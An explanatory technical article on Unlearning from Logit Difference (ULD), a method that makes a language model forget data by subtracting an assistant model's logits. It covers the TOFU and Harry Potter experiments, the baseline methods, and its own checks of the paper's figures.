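# Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD): making a language model forget by subtracting an assistant model's predictions

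## What unlearning asks of a language model, and how the usual training fails

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though certain data had never been part of its training. For large language models, the demand comes mainly from privacy and copyright concerns. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Research has moved quickly since 2023, but according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the field is still in its early stages, and basic problems remain open, including how to define and evaluate unlearning.

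Ji, Liu and colleagues presented Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD) in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. To make a model forget, ULD leaves the original model unchanged and subtracts a second model's predictions from its output. It takes this indirect approach because training the model itself to forget goes wrong.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

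A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Isaac Newton was a famous", and the next token can only be "physicist", with a logit of 5, "mathematician", with 4, or "painter", with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

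The usual measure of how bad a prediction is during training is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.33 if that token is "physicist" and 4.3 if it is "painter". Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers this loss.

### The retrained model as the standard

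Unlearning should make the target model (the original model) lose what is particular to the forget set and keep everything else. If the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, the model should stop reproducing their sentences and stop answering questions about their plot, but perform as well as before on everything else. Developers can't list everything the model should keep, so they use a retain set, a small sample that represents it.

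The standard benchmark for unlearning is the retrained model, meaning one that went through the same training with the forget set left out. Because training involves chance, two such runs give slightly different models, so the strict definition compares distributions of models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defends a version in which unlearning is exact if the procedure yields models with the same distribution as retraining would, and approximate if the two distributions lie within some stated distance of each other. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching the retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts does not establish exact unlearning.

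Unlearning methods are needed because retraining, the standard, is usually impractical. Lizzo and Heck (2026) note in *Unlearning in LLMs* that retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

A model retrained without the forgotten data still responds to questions about it. When Ji and colleagues asked one for the memorable books of Takashi Nakamura, an invented author absent from its training, it fluently made up some titles. A model that refuses every such question therefore scores very well on tests that only penalize right answers, but it moves away from the retrained model's behavior, which is the standard. Yoon and colleagues object to much of the literature for this reason. They would keep the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at the retrained model, and they class ULD's subtraction as an inference-time intervention because it leaves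 the weights unchanged.

### TOFU: a case where the standard is affordable

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, reduced the computation needed for retraining by using a small set of invented facts. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. One of these was Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning. Producing a retrained model therefore takes just one more fine-tuning run, on only the authors it should remember. The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions. According to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), TOFU had become the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning by late 2025.

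Its central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question $q$ the benchmark supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_k$ in the same form. One right answer reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction"; a wrong one puts "Romance" in the last place. The truth ratio compares their probabilities:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\hat a_k \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

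The exponents correct for the length of each answer in tokens. The ratio uses the paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the data. The ratio is well below 1 when the model retains the fact and higher when it does not.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Each model yields one truth ratio per forget question, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets of ratios. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, which is roughly how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. Higher is better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, and many have read the score that way.

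The test cannot show that much. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test detected no difference, and a test on few questions can miss a large one. By the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix, the gap between the curves must reach about 0.30 to give a p-value below 0.05 with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. A model with a gap of 0.25 could therefore pass on the 1% task and fail badly on the 10% task. Even the target model, before any unlearning, gets a p-value of about 0.0005 on the 1% task, compared with $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task.

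A low p-value can also mislead. Maini and colleagues ran the test on plain Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the authors. The p-value was 0.165 on the 1% forget set, 0.03 on the 5% set and 0.003 on the 10% set. The model fails on the two larger sets even though it has nothing to forget, presumably because fine-tuning on the other authors changes how a model scores answers of this form, regardless of the facts it has learned.

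Maini and colleagues also note that a model that produces gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so get a good forget quality. This did not happen in their own check, where the test easily distinguished a model with random weights. Forget quality therefore needs to be read alongside model utility, which combines three scores: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer (ROUGE-L), and a version of the truth ratio reversed so that higher is better. The benchmark takes all three on the retained fictional authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

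### The usual objective

The direct way to unlearn is to fine-tune the target model itself, with one term for each goal:

$$\min_{\theta'} \; -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta') + \beta\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta')$$

Here $\theta'$ denotes the weights of the model being trained. $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ measure how badly it predicts the forget set and the retain set, and the retain weight $\beta$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Because the forget term has a minus sign, training pushes the loss on the forget set up. Methods of this kind were the mainstream in 2024, and Xu and colleagues, who reviewed work up to August 2026, still describe most optimisation-based methods as combining a forget term and a retain term.

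The methods differ mostly in what they use in place of $-L_{\text{forget}}$. The simplest, gradient ascent, uses cross-entropy with the sign flipped, so training minimises $\log p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ for each forget question $x$ and its answer $y$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique borrowed from training on human preferences, gives the model something to put in the answer's place. It rewards a reply such as "I don't know", written $y_{\text{idk}}$, over the true answer:

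$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\gamma \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)} - \gamma \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before unlearning. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, drops the replacement and keeps only the push away from the true answer:

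$$\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

(The original papers write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but here $\beta$ is already the retain weight. In both formulas, the appendix of the ULD paper prints the same parameters in the numerator and denominator, which would make every ratio equal to 1.) As $\gamma$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

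The two common choices for the retain term are ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set and the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / p_{\text{ref},i})$. The KL divergence is zero when the model's predictions on that set are the same as before unlearning, and it grows as they drift.

The ranking of these combinations depends on what the score includes. Xu and colleagues describe matched tests on TOFU in which gradient ascent plus a retain loss strongly suppresses the forget set but produces a model far from the retrained reference, which lowers its privacy score. If the total score excludes privacy, the ranking reverses in its favour.

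### Degenerate output and lost knowledge

ULD is a response to two failures of this objective. The first comes from the minus sign. Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, which cannot fall below zero. The minus sign makes training maximize it instead, and because it has no upper limit, gradient ascent can always increase it further. The loss is 0.7 when the right token has probability $p = 0.5$, 6.9 when it has one in a thousand, and 20.7 when it has one in a billion. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to the right token's own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the answer and nearly 1 when the answer's probability is close to zero.

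Plain gradient ascent also penalises the wrong words. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a TOFU answer, "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only the last two words carry the fact, but gradient ascent penalises "wrote in the genre of" too, and the model needs those words for other sentences.

Ji and colleagues give an example of the result. They use gradient ascent with a KL retain term, with a forget set about Isaac Newton and a retain set that covers Aristotle. Neither set mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The questions ask when and where each man was born. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

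| After epoch | Newton (to forget) | Aristotle (in the retain set) | Hinton (in neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | declines to answer | correct | declines to answer |
| 10 | "Sorry Christmas Christmas…" | right year, then "Christmas" repeated | an apology, then "Christmas" repeated |

(Newton's birthday was Christmas Day, so the debris comes from the very answer that was supposed to disappear.)

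NPO makes this failure less severe. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor is only 0.18 for an answer at a tenth of its original probability. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic-regression model, that the model's weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only to its logarithm under NPO, which is far slower but still has no end point. DPO avoids gibberish but can collapse in a different way. In one of their examples, a model after DPO with a retain loss answered a question about the first president of the United States with "I don't know that."

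The last column of the table shows the second failure, catastrophic forgetting. After epoch 5 the model still answers questions about Aristotle, whom the retain set covers, but it has forgotten Hinton as well as Newton. A few hundred retain examples cannot represent everything a model learned from trillions of tokens, and whatever they leave out is unprotected.

The TOFU experiments suggest that the retain set's limited coverage explains only part of the damage. Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain loss to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the invented authors. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, even though the retain set came from that group. Answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about general facts hardly at all. Each pass used only 200 of the 3,800 retained questions, but similarity to the forget set clearly matters too, because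 a model stores similar facts in overlapping ways and changing one affects the others.

One remedy is to increase $\beta$, the weight of the retain loss, but this helps only up to a point. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with NPO on the 10% task, raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both model utility and forget quality, but raising it further to 5 made forget quality worse. Another remedy is to stop early. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, after which forget quality dropped sharply. TOFU users can identify that peak because the benchmark includes a retrained model to compare against. A developer with a real deletion request has no such model, so they can't tell when to stop.

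Even if training stops at the right time, the model may retain the knowledge. Ren and colleagues collect evidence that models "unlearned" by gradient ascent still produce the right answer when the prompt contains only part of the original question, and that further fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring the forgotten material back. This evidence suggests that changing the weights does not guarantee that the knowledge is removed, and that these methods differ less from one that only filters the output than they first appear to.

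Ji and colleagues attribute both failures to the fact that a model should keep far more knowledge than it should forget, and that the knowledge to keep is harder to specify. They reverse the two goals and give them to a separate assistant model, which only has to learn what the original model should forget.

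## How to build the assistant and subtract its logits

ULD has a training stage and a generation stage. In training, a developer teaches the assistant model to remember the forget set and to predict nothing in particular on other text. In generation, the target model and the assistant read the same text, and the software subtracts the assistant's logits from the target's before it chooses each new token. With $l$ for the target's logits, $l_a$ for the assistant's and $\alpha$ for the subtraction weight, the result is

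$$l_f = l - \alpha\, l_a$$

Ji and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biography of Isaac Newton as the forget set. After "Isaac Newton was a famous", the target model and the assistant both give "physicist" a high score, so the subtraction lowers that word's score. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant gives every word the same score, so the subtraction leaves the target's prediction unchanged.

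### Training data

The assistant learns from augmented versions of the forget set and the retain set. For TOFU, Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two paraphrases of each question-answer pair in the forget set and two false answers to each question. On the 10% task, the 400 original pairs and 800 paraphrases make 1,200 forget items. The 800 false answers and 400 pairs about the remaining fictional authors make 1,200 retain items. The 5% task has 600 items of each kind, and the 1% task has 120 of each.

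The assistant is trained on paraphrases because users will rarely word a question exactly as the forget set does. An assistant trained only on the original wording might not favor any answer to a reworded question, and subtracting its logits would then leave the target's answer unchanged. The paraphrases also matter for the score because TOFU's truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer.

The retain items include the false answers, even though these concern the authors to be forgotten. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false one might name romance, and the assistant should learn to favor no particular word on that sentence. Without such examples, it might produce a memorized answer to any similar question, including one about another author's genre. The subtraction would then damage answers that the target should keep. Ji and colleagues say the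 false answers mark the boundary of the knowledge to be forgotten.

In their second experiment, the researchers use 400 passages from the Harry Potter novels, each 512 tokens long. Two paraphrases of each passage bring the forget items to 1,200. The retain items are 400 paragraphs from C4, a collection of web text, with no false versions. The researchers concede that suitable augmentations for a new dataset can be hard to find.

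### Architecture

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and an output head converts the last layer's result into logits. Llama-2-7B is a transformer with 32 layers. Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first eight and connect the output head to the eighth.

This guarantees that both models have the same vocabulary. Subtraction makes sense only if, say, the 500th logit belongs to the same token in both. Earlier methods that combined two models' logits mostly relied on a separately pretrained model with a matching vocabulary, which isn't available for every target.

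All the weights that come from the target stay frozen. Training changes only the LoRA adapters (the name is short for low-rank adaptation), which are pairs of small matrices that run alongside the frozen ones. Where the original layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + \frac{s}{r}\,BAx$$

$A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. ULD sets both the rank $r$ and the scaling constant $s$ to 32, so the fraction equals 1. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but its adapter has about 262,000.

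Ji and colleagues give the assistant's size as 1.1 billion parameters in one passage and 1.3 billion in another, but both figures are too low. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers in the input embeddings and another in the output head.

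| Part of the assistant | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices, 8 layers | 0.54 |
| Feed-forward matrices, 8 layers | 1.08 |
| Input embeddings | 0.13 |
| Output head | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.88 |

The assistant's feed-forward matrices have 1.08 billion parameters, or 1.34 billion with the embeddings and the head, so the published figures may leave out the attention matrices. With those included, the assistant is about 28% of the size of the full model, which has 6.74 billion parameters. This is a reduction of 72% rather than the "more than 80%" in the paper.

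The paper also gives the number of trainable parameters as both 0.02% and 0.2% of the target's total, while Ji's conference slides give 0.28%. Rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in each of the eight layers have 19.99 million parameters, which fits the paper's count of just under 20 million. That is 0.30% of the target's total, so the figure in the slides is the closest.

### The training objective

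Ji and colleagues write the assistant's objective as $L_{\text{forget}} - \beta L_{\text{retain}}$, the conventional objective with both signs reversed. The minus sign looks like a return to the old trouble, a loss that training can push up forever. But their definition of $L_{\text{retain}}$ contains a minus sign of its own, and the two cancel. Written out, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'_f}\big[-\log p_\phi(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'_r}\Big[-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\log p_\phi(i\mid x)\Big]$$

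Here $\phi$ stands for the adapters' weights, $D'_f$ and $D'_r$ for the augmented forget and retain sets, and $V$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the forget items, so its minimum is zero. The second is cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, in which every token has probability $1/V$. Its minimum is $\log V$, reached when the assistant's prediction is uniform. For 32,000 tokens that minimum is about 10.4, so with a retain weight $\beta$ of 6.5 the objective cannot fall below 67.4.

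The objective trains the assistant toward a uniform distribution on the retain set instead of exactly reversing the conventional objective. An exact reversal would maximize the assistant's ordinary prediction loss on that set, which is gradient ascent again, and that loss has no upper limit. The forget term is also more stable than gradient ascent, because its gradient shrinks as the assistant becomes sure of the answer.

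The two terms do conflict when a false answer starts with the same words as the true one. After "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", the forget term raises the probability of "Historical", while the retain term pushes toward a uniform distribution. Suppose the loss covers every token of an answer, every item has equal weight, and both false answers share this opening. The true answer then has a weight of 1, and the false answers have a combined weight of 2 × 6.5 = 13. The loss is lowest when "Historical" has a probability of about 1/14, or 7%, and the rest is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

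This compromise is enough for forgetting, even with a heavy retain weight. The assistant gives every other token a probability of only about 0.003%, so its logit for "Historical" is 7.8 higher than for any other token. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the subtraction lowers "Historical" by 5.9 logits relative to every alternative, which divides its odds by about 350.

### Why a flat assistant changes nothing, and whether it is flat

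If the assistant gives every token the same logit $c$, the subtraction lowers all of the target's logits by $\alpha c$. The gaps between them stay the same, so the probabilities don't change.

The same holds for contrastive decoding, an earlier method that improves a large model's writing by subtracting a small model's log-probabilities. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the small model gives every token the same probability, the subtraction leaves the large model's preferences unchanged.

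ULD depends on the assistant making flat, near-uniform predictions on everything the target should keep, almost none of which is in the retain set. Ji and colleagues argue that it will, because it was not trained on this knowledge, but its eight layers and output head come from the target, which was. Removing the upper 24 layers makes the predictions worse, but they can still be confident. The adapters have to learn from at most 1,200 retain items to make the predictions flat on all other text.

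The published evidence suggests that the assistant's predictions stay largely uniform on subjects outside its training data. In the Newton example, ULD gave the same correct answer about Geoffrey Hinton, who appears in neither training set, after one, five and ten epochs. This is weak evidence, because ULD always picks the token with the highest score, so its answer can stay the same even when the assistant's predictions are far from uniform. If the target's first choice leads by 5 logits and the assistant favors the same token by 6, ULD subtracts 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 from that lead, and the token still wins by 0.5.

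Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy per token, is more sensitive because it depends on the probabilities themselves. In the Harry Potter experiment, perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text rose from 9.81 to 9.95, so the average loss rose by only 0.014. When Ji and colleagues removed all the ordinary retain questions on the 10% TOFU task, leaving only the false answers about forgotten authors, model utility fell from 0.62 to just 0.61.

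The assistant's distribution seems to be less flat on text close to the forget set. On the same task, with all the retain items in place, the overlap between the model's answers about the remaining invented authors and the reference answers fell from 98.2 to 85.9. These results all measure the combined output, so they test the assistant only indirectly. The paper does not measure the assistant's own distribution on unseen text.

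### Subtracting the logits

The two experiments share most of their settings:

| Setting | TOFU | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Retain weight $\beta$ | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Epochs | 10 | 5 |
| Subtraction weight $\alpha$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Filter rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(The paper's appendix prints $\beta$ for the subtraction weight as well, and it lists a learning rate of 0.001 for both experiments.)

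For a worked example, take the prompt "Newton was a famous" and a vocabulary of four tokens, one of them a stray token that makes no sense here. The target on its own gives "physicist" a probability of 0.84. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the subtraction has this effect:

| Token | Target logit | Assistant logit | After subtraction | Probability, no filter | Probability, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
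| physicist | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| writer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| painter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| stray token | −2 | −8 | 4 | 0.61 | 0 |

The logit for "physicist" falls by 3, which puts it below "writer". But the stray token's logit rises by 6, because subtracting a large negative number raises it, and without a filter that token would have the highest score.

Subtracting the logits divides the target's probability for each token by the assistant's probability raised to the power $\alpha$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A token overtakes a higher-ranked one when $\alpha$ times the assistant's logit gap between them exceeds the target's. "Physicist" leads "writer" by 2 in the target's logits and by 4 in the assistant's, so the two tie at $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for Harry Potter, and any larger $\alpha$ reverses their order.

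The assistant therefore has to be more one-sided than the target. If it reproduced the target's logits, subtraction with $\alpha = 0.75$ would leave a quarter of each logit. The distribution would be flatter, but the answer meant to be forgotten would still be the most likely.

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, note that developers choose $\alpha$ by hand. They treat ULD as a special case of a broader family of corrections and prove that, under certain conditions, such a correction does not on average move a model further from the retrained model. The result applies to ULD if $\alpha$ is below a limit that can be estimated from data and a uniform distribution predicts the retrained model's output at least as well as the assistant does.

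The second condition plausibly holds for the word that carries a forgotten fact, since the assistant is confident of an answer that the retrained model never learned. It is doubtful for the surrounding words, because the assistant memorizes whole sentences, including phrases like "wrote in the genre of", which the retrained model also predicts with confidence. Koh and colleagues criticized gradient ascent for penalizing such words. ULD does not train this penalty into the target's weights, so it affects other sentences only where the assistant's predictions are not flat.

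### The token filter

Li and colleagues describe a real case like the stray token in the example. In one context, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under their large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under their small one. The token was nonsense, but its difference in log-probability was about 10.6, larger than for any sensible continuation. To prevent this, they ruled out tokens to which the large model assigns a very low probability.

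Ji and colleagues use such a filter with a rate of 0.01. They give no formula but cite earlier methods, including contrastive decoding, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *PruneCD* (2025), a later contrastive method, uses the same rule. Ji and colleagues credit the repository of DoLa, another contrastive method, in their released code, so ULD's filter is very probably relative to the top token too.

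*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) applies the rule to logits by keeping a token if its logit is at least the highest logit plus the logarithm of the rate. For a rate of 0.01, that logarithm is −4.6, so the cutoff in the Newton example is 5 − 4.6 = 0.4, which removes the stray token and keeps the other three. The filter uses the target's logits from before the subtraction, so the assistant doesn't affect which tokens pass.

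The filter also makes the assistant's task easier. The assistant's logits have to be level only across the tokens that pass, often just a few, because unevenness among the thousands of others has no effect on the generated text. When scoring a fixed text, however, giving removed tokens zero probability would make the perplexity infinite if the text contained even one of them. The scoring that produced the perplexity of 9.95 must therefore have handled those tokens differently, but the paper does not describe how.

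A more serious problem arises when only one token passes the filter, because the software then has to choose it, however much the subtraction lowers its score. Only one token can pass when the target gives its first choice a probability above about 0.9901, since the remaining tokens together then have less than a hundredth of that probability. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would have almost the same effect, so the problem hardly depends on which version of the filter ULD uses.

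This is an advantage for contrastive decoding. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". Both models give "orn" a probability near 1 after "unic", so subtraction would leave it with no lead over bad continuations, but the filter removes those continuations. In ULD, the filter also protects the spelling of words, but it can protect a memorized fact in the same way. If the target gives "Historical" a 99.5% probability of coming next, the assistant cannot prevent it from appearing.

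Ji and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but it clearly does not happen everywhere. When asked about Takashi Nakamura's memorable books, the target recited the titles from its training data, while ULD kept the phrase "memorable tomes like" and followed it with invented titles. ULD's answer had already changed the memorized wording a few words in, from "flair" to "flamboyant style". An early change like this probably helps, because the target then continues a sentence it never memorized and may predict the next word less confidently.

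Contrastive decoding uses a filter rate of 0.1, at which subtraction can't displace any first choice with a probability above 0.91. ULD's rate of 0.01 protects far fewer memorized answers. Lowering the rate further would expose more of them to subtraction but would also let nonsense tokens through. In the Newton example, the stray token has about 0.0009 times the probability of "physicist", so it would pass the filter and be chosen at any rate below that.

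## What the published experiments show

Ji and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU's invented authors and on the Harry Potter passages. In both experiments they compared it with nine conventional methods: gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone, with cross-entropy on the retain set ("+GD"), and with KL divergence ("+KL"). They also ran three versions of Offset, which Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Like ULD, Offset leaves the target model unchanged and corrects its logits with smaller models, but it trains the correction with the conventional objective.

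### Forgetting invented authors

The target model on TOFU was Llama-2-chat-7B, fine-tuned on all 200 invented authors. Each cell in the table gives the results for the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, in that order. The last column gives the ROUGE-L overlap, from 0 to 100, between the model's answers about the remaining authors and the reference answers.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
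|---|---|---|---|
| Target, before unlearning | 0.001 / $3\times10^{-16}$ / $2\times10^{-19}$ | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 98.2 / 98.2 / 98.2 |
| Retrained model | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 98.5 / 98.1 / 98.2 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 98.3 / 93.4 / 85.9 |
| NPO | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 62.8 / 24.6 / 15.3 |
| NPO+GD | 0.58 / 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.44 / 0.53 | 63.1 / 36.5 / 41.1 |
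| Offset-GA+KL | 0.27 / $10^{-4}$ / $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.52 / 0 / 0.04 | 45.8 / 0 / 2.9 |
| Offset-DPO+KL | 0.13 / $2\times10^{-8}$ / $3\times10^{-9}$ | 0.12 / 0 / 0.02 | 19.1 / 0 / 1.4 |
| Offset-NPO+KL | 0.41 / $5\times10^{-10}$ / $4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.43 / 0.59 / 0.48 | 34.5 / 40.9 / 34.8 |

(The retrained model's forget quality is 1 because the test compares it with itself.)

Ji and colleagues write that ULD loses 0% of model utility, while NPO, the strongest competitor on forget quality, loses 17% on average. The 17% matches the average loss for NPO+GD, whose utility is 8%, 29% and 15% below the target model's on the three tasks. Plain NPO loses 16%, 69% and 58%, an average of 48%.

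ULD does lose a little of the knowledge it is meant to keep. On the 10% task, its ROUGE-L on the retained authors is 85.9, compared with 98.2 for the target model. This drop has little effect on model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine scores, because ROUGE-L on the retained authors is one of the highest of the nine. If the other eight scores stayed the same, the drop would lower a utility of 0.62 by only about 0.006. The damage grows with the forget set, from nothing at 1% to 5 points at 5% and 12 at 10%, and Ji and colleagues did not test larger sets. But 85.9 is still more than twice the 41.1 achieved on the same task by NPO+GD, the best of the nine conventional methods on this measure.

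ULD's forget quality falls from 0.99 to 0.52 as the forget set grows, but this doesn't mean that it forgets less well. According to *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), forget quality is approximately $2e^{-nD^2}$, where $n$ is the number of forget questions and $D$ is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative curves. By this formula, ULD's gap shrinks from about 0.13 to 0.07 and then 0.06 as the forget set grows. (The approximation is rough for p-values near 1, and the full formula gives about 0.10 for the first gap.) The score still falls because the increase in $n$ outweighs the decrease in $D$, which makes the test stricter overall.

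By the same conversion, ULD's lead over NPO+GD on the 10% task looks small, at about five questions in 400. The target model starts with a gap of 0.33, which NPO+GD reduces to 0.07 and ULD to 0.06. ULD's clear advantage on TOFU is that it preserves more of the model's other knowledge.

Comparisons between retrained models provide another reference point for ULD's p-values. Maini and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors and compared the three models on the forget questions they shared. The p-values were 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99. ULD's 0.99 on the 1% task matches the highest of these, and its 0.73 on the 5% task is slightly below the lowest.

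Offset's very low scores probably exaggerate ULD's lead. They come from a version that Ji and colleagues wrote after finding no official code. On the 5% task with gradient ascent and KL divergence, it scored 0 on the retained authors. In Huang and colleagues' own test, with the same objective and number of forgotten authors, Offset scored 46.1 on retained authors, 80.4 on real authors and 84.9 on world facts. Their target model was larger (13 billion parameters), and they adjusted the learning rate until the model's ROUGE-L on the forget set matched the retrained model's, while Ji and colleagues used one fixed rate for all baselines. Even so, 46.1 is only half of ULD's 93.4.

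### Forgetting Harry Potter

For the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-instruct for one epoch on the 400 passages to simulate accidental training on copyrighted text. After unlearning, they gave each model the first 200 tokens of an excerpt and compared its continuation with the real one using two metrics. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

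| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the books | 0.74 | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24 |
| Target, after training on them | 8.02 | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93 |
| ULD | 0.67 | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85 |
| NPO+GD | 0.82 | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77 |
| Offset-NPO+KL | 0.58 | 8.55 | 19.43 | 58.72 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 48.13 | 35.59 |

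ULD preserves general ability almost completely here, far better than any other method. But the six benchmarks test skills such as answering yes-or-no questions and everyday physical reasoning, which have little to do with fantasy novels. On TOFU, the damage appeared in answers about authors similar to the forgotten ones. The Harry Potter experiment has no comparable test, such as perplexity on other children's fantasy.

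The text overlap is harder to interpret. ULD's output overlaps with the books less than the model's output did before it was trained on the passages, and Ji and colleagues take this as a sign of effective unlearning. They may be right, because Mistral's original training data probably included parts of Harry Potter, which is quoted all over the web, and ULD could have suppressed that knowledge too. A model never trained on any of the books' text would then also score below 8.97.

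ULD may instead overcorrect. Any fluent continuation shares common words such as "the" and "and" with the real one, so a model that doesn't know the books should not have a very low ROUGE-L score. Yet ULD scored 4.58, close to the scores of DPO, which produced refusals such as "I have no knowledge on that subject." The assistant also memorizes ordinary words, so subtracting its predictions may suppress them. The paper's one sample fits this explanation. ULD continued "Dumbledore was trying to keep" with "Severus safe until such time his powers returned", which is missing "as" after "time".

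That continuation also names Severus and, a few words later, Lord Voldemort. Ji and colleagues tested whether the model reproduces the text. They did not ask it questions about the plot, although their definition of forgetting the novels includes being unable to answer such questions.

### False answers instead of "I don't know"

ULD has no built-in way to admit ignorance, so it tends to replace a forgotten answer with a false one. When Ji and colleagues asked for Takashi Nakamura's memorable books on the 10% task, the models answered as follows:

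| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Target | "The Breath Between Waves" and three other titles from the training data |
| Retrained model | invented titles, including "The Shrouded Samurai" |
| ULD | invented titles, including "Kaleidoscope City" |
| NPO | "The Breath Between Waves" |
| NPO+GD | invented titles, with the author's name misspelled |
| DPO | a refusal |
| Gradient ascent | "work" repeated |

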